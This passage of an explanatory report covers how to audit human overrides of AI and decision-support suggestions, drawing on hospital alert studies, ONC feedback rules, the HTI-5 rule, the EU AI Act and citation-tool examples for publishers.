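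These estimates depend on accurate probabilities. In a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities, the measure wrongly showed value in up to half of the cases where there was none. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by counting how often editors change a decision and re-judging those changes.

### Items that never get a verdict

Any comparison of editors with an AI tool needs outcomes for the items the editors removed, and these are often missing because nobody follows up on deleted sources. Alur and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they could see whether patients sent home came back within 30 days.

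Confidence-based routing leaves another gap, because editors never see the items the system accepts automatically. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which AI answers to send to an editor. The system sends an answer if the probability that the editor will change it is above a threshold, which is higher for answers that take more effort to review. It is designed to skip as few faulty answers as possible, but in real use it can't count the ones it skips. The researchers could count them only by using test questions whose answers they already had.

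Auditing a record of overrides requires random samples from every group of items, including those no editor saw. A publisher that accepts 20,000 items automatically and sends 10,000 to editors would need to sample the automatic acceptances, the items editors removed and the items they kept.

Some items may still be impossible to judge, perhaps because a page has disappeared and the log kept no copy. The auditor shouldn't simply leave them out. Suppose 20 of the 200 sampled removals can't be judged and reviewers find 45 of the other 180 valid. The sample then contains between 45 and 65 valid items, which means that the editors lost between 675 and 975 valid items overall, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the missing items assumes that they resemble the rest, which could be badly wrong if editors remove obscure web pages more readily than journal articles and those pages also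 disappear sooner.

### How hospitals found their faulty alerts

In McCoy's framework, reviewers judge the alert and the clinician's response separately, which gives four categories. The table shows what Park and colleagues found when they used it.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert appropriate** | Success: 13 | Non-adherence: 15 |
| **Alert inappropriate** | Justifiable override: 340 | Unintended adverse consequence: 8 |

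The other six cases are those where reviewers could not judge the response.

In McCoy's study, as HealthExec reports, reviewers judged 391 of the 487 alerts appropriate (80%), compared with 7% in Park and colleagues' Korean study. Yet the override rates were similar, at 82% and 93%. An auditor who looked only at those rates might recommend the same remedy for both hospitals, even though the Korean hospital mainly needed better alerts. The samples aren't directly comparable, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode.

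Overrides can also reveal faults in the software. At Partners HealthCare, a large American hospital group, a student reading override comments happened to notice that some were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then studied the comments systematically in *Cranky comments*. From May 2015 to March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' records. 62 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved, so at least 27% of the 282 rules had a fault.

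One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that it appeared when the patient's potassium was normal or a test was on file. The alert misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means the blood cells had burst. After the hospital fixed the rule, alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

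Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because the rule didn't classify carvedilol as one ("On carvedilol!!!!!!!"). A third recommended blood tests for patients who were using cyclosporine only as eye drops, which don't require testing.

Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quick way to find the faulty rules. A random 20 of the 120 rules would include about 12 faulty ones. Ranking the rules by how often people commented put only 8 faulty ones in the top 20. Ranking them by the share of comments containing words or punctuation listed as signs of annoyance put 16 there, and a simple machine-learning classifier put 17. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital group decided people could read all of them. It now emails the comments to the responsible team every day, with the angry ones highlighted.

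Comments can't reveal an alert that failed to appear, and few people write them when the software makes it difficult. They also need checking, because an annoyed user may be wrong. An alert can also be faulty without an error in its logic. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, one alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because a diagnosis such as depression was on the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come to hospital for something else.

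A publisher could read its editors' comments in the same way. If several editors write "wrong year" about sources from one archive, the tool may be reading a paper's upload date instead of its publication date. Fixing that error in the tool would prevent more mistakes than correcting each citation by hand.

### What the law requires

American certification rules require some hospital software to collect user feedback, but the required record is basic. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a regulation from the federal office for health information technology, requires certified software to let users give electronic feedback on evidence-based decision support. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), the record must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, any feedback they gave, the date and the location.

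That is enough to calculate each user's override rate, but not to judge whether an override was right. The minimum leaves out the AI's confidence, the user's first judgement and what happened later. It also doesn't apply to predictive tools, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The rule requires the software to have the feature but doesn't require hospitals to audit the results.

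In October 2026, ONC issued a final rule that will loosen these requirements, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that it removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as its training data and known limits, or apply risk management to those tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The feedback requirement still applies in early December, but hospitals should check the amended regulation before relying on that requirement after 28 December.

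Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own records of overrides, reversed outputs and review times. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which an AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. That is a strong reason to investigate the AI, but it doesn't prove that all the reversals were right.

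The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices but generally not tools that suggest citations. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under Article 14, the systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

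These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, they are not yet binding in December 2026.

Neither set of rules requires anyone to find out whether overrides were correct. Six months is also too short for some audits, since a cancer that readers dismissed may take years to appear and a journal may take just as long to retract a paper.

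### What to do with the results

An audit can help an organisation repair the AI tool, coach its editors or change which items they see. If the bad suggestions come mainly from one database or one type of document, it is best to repair the tool first, because that helps every editor.

Coaching works best with specific examples. Editors often hear about bad sources they let through but rarely about good ones they removed, so some of the 50 valid removals in the sample would be useful to show them. The sample is too small to rank editors. If ten editors each contributed 20 of the 200 sampled removals, and reviewers found 5 of one editor's 20 valid, the 95% interval for that editor's share would run from about 6% to 44%. Publishing a ranking could also make editors afraid to remove anything. The Kenyan clinics' "left in red" rate had a similar problem because it counted sensible overrides as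 failures.

The auditor can compare the editors' skill with the tool's quality to decide which suggestions editors should review. In the example, 74% of the AI's suggestions were valid. Editors kept 90% of the valid suggestions and caught 87% of the bad ones, so they removed three bad ones for each good one. At those rates, their removals would do more harm than good once more than about 90% of suggestions were valid, if losing a good item and keeping a bad one were equally harmful. If the audit found that 97% of the tool's high-confidence suggestions were valid, and editors performed equally well on those, they would remove about 98 good items per 1,000 to catch 26 bad ones. The publisher should probably accept such items automatically and check a random sample, unless keeping a bad source would do much more harm than losing a good one.

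Companies may also want to use overrides to train the next version of the tool. Mirrokni and colleagues consider editors' corrections valuable training data, and their method treats the editor's final answer as correct. But if a developer in the example labelled every removed item "bad" and every kept item "good", 25% of the "bad" labels would be wrong, compared with 5% of the "good" ones. Editors would also remove some sources because they were duplicates or to replace them with better ones, and the AI should not learn that those sources fail to support their claims.

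Random mistakes in the labels would mostly add noise, but editors' mistakes tend to follow patterns. If editors wrongly delete sound papers from unfamiliar journals, a model trained on their decisions will learn to stop suggesting papers from those journals. The override rate will then fall, which looks like progress, and the next audit will find few wrongly removed papers because the tool no longer suggests them.

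Developers should train the tool on verdicts from blind reviewers where they can, and set aside some of the re-judged items to test the new version. They should also have the tool propose a small random share of the sources it would otherwise suppress, so that reviewers can check whether any are valid.
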